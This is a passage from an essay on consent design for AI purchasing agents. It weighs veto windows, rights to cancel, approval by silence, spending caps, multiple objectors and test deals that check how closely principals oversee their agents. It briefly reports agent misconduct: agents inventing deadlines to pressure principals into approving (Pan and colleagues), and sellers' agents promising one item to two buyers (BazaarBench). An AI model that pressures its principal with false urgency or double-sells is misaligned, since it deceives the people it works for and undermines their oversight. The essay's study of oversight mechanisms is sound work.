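A veto window burdens more sellers than a right to cancel does. In the example of 400 deals a week, a two-day window delays every deal so that the owner can stop an average of 0.64 harmful ones. Sellers wait a total of 800 days a week, or 1,250 days for each harmful deal she stops. With a right to cancel, nobody waits, and only the sellers whose deals she cancels have to take goods back. She may also catch more harmful deals, because some mistakes become obvious on delivery. The man with two snowboards, for example, discovered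 his mistake when he went to collect the second.

A right to cancel is no use to a user when the deal can't be undone, as with a ticket for tonight's concert, a document her agent has already shown to a rival, or money sent to a stranger who disappears. In those cases, a delay before commitment and a requirement for her explicit consent are both more useful.

Either arrangement also gives the buyer an advantage, because she can leave for a better offer while the window is open and the seller can't. A private seller who has to hold a bicycle for two days may lose another buyer, so he can reasonably ask for a deposit or a higher price. Delays add up when one deal depends on another. If three people each have two days to object, and each waits for the one before, the last deal takes six days to settle. Sellers' agents may also promise the same item to a second buyer during the window, as BazaarBench's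 agents did even without such delays.

### The case for passage and the case for lapse

People who want unread deals to pass can point out that most deals are good, that many bad ones are easy to undo, and that people have limited attention. Requiring an explicit yes doesn't create more attention. Claude Code's users approved 97 per cent of requests, and 42 of the Stillwater customers signed for an incorrect balance. A principal who has to approve everything may approve without reading, and her approval then makes it harder to blame the agent or its provider.

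This case is strongest if she has set clear limits in advance. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has explored having users sign a document that sets out an agent's task and the rules it must follow. Under such a mandate, her silence only has to show that she doesn't want to stop an ordinary deal of a type she has already authorised.

One argument for letting unread deals lapse is that someone who never saw a notice hasn't met Simmons's conditions for consent. Another is that when silence approves a deal, an agent rewarded for closing deals does better if its principal never opens its notices. If deals instead lapse without her approval, the agent needs her attention, so it has a reason to bring her fewer deals and explain them clearly. But it also has a reason to press her for a yes, as some agents did by inventing deadlines in the experiment by Pan and colleagues.

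Lapsing also limits the damage when something goes badly wrong. If the owner is in hospital for three weeks, her agent can't commit her to 1,200 unread deals. A spending cap can give her much of that protection with fewer drawbacks. She could let deals of up to $100 go through unless she objects, until they add up to $2,000 in a week, and require her explicit approval for anything after that.

Whether an unanswered deal lapses or goes through should therefore depend on the deal. If 2 per cent of deals are harmful, letting unanswered deals lapse is better only when a harmful deal loses at least 49 times what a good one gains, but if 30 per cent are harmful, 2.3 times is enough. Deals outside the agent's instructions, deals flagged by an automated check and deals with an unknown seller are probably closer to the 30 per cent case. Explicit consent also suits irreversible deals, because their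 losses are larger. For routine, reversible purchases within a cap, the evidence favours approval by silence.

### Clocks, objectors and test deals

An objection window that starts when the principal opens the notice would have protected Rickes, the employee who said he never saw his four emails. But if the principal never opens it, the deal stays pending forever, much like the federal land plans that Congress could overturn years later because nobody had submitted them. The designer therefore has to set a final date and choose what happens if the notice is still unopened then. Opening a notice also doesn't mean reading it. *Anumati* (Kadaboina 2026) describes a consumer technology company where people spent a median of less than four seconds on the screen for accepting new terms.

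A principal should be able to object without giving reasons, as governments can under SOLAS. Having to explain an objection to a $20 purchase would discourage her from objecting. The software can ask for a reason afterwards, because the agent can learn different things from "too expensive" and "I already have one." The drawback is that sellers can't tell an honest objection from one made because the buyer found a better price. A marketplace could limit this problem by publishing how often each buyer withdraws.

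Adding people who can object to deals helps less than it seems. If two people each read 40 of the 400 deals at random and spot 80 per cent of the harmful ones they read, they catch about 15 per cent of all harmful deals, compared with 8 per cent for one person. Each may also assume that the other is checking. Dividing the deals between them is better, as is giving them different questions, so that one looks for bad prices and the other for things the company doesn't need. In the Oil-for-Food Programme, two governments read the same contracts for the same danger and between them missed most of the kickbacks. For the same reason, a second AI model is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the agent it checks.

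Thirty-six members of the European Parliament can force a vote on whether Parliament should give up its time to object. A company could similarly let any employee or automated check put a hold on a deal, which would not reject it but would require the owner's explicit approval. This might focus attention on particular deals, as seems to happen when MPs choose which instruments to debate. But holds are easy to overuse, and France complained that the United States did so with Iraqi contracts. The company should track how many held deals turn out to be harmless.

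The software could occasionally send the principal a test deal, which is a notice of a made-up harmful deal. Researchers did much the same with audit letters and with Claude Code's prompts. With ten test deals a week, the owner in the example would read about 52 of them in a year. If she caught 80 per cent of those, she would know her true catch rate to within about 11 percentage points. The software could also record how many notices she never opened, so she could tell whether she was failing to open the notices or failing to spot the errors in them.

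The results would apply only to the kinds of error tested. A provider that wants its product to look safe has a reason to choose errors that are easy to catch, so somebody else should choose them. Some tests should copy the failure that Microsoft found, with a price inside the principal's limit but far above what the seller would have taken. If she approves nearly all of those deals, more careful reading won't help her. The notice needs to include something to compare the price with, such as the other offers the agent received or recent sale prices for similar items.
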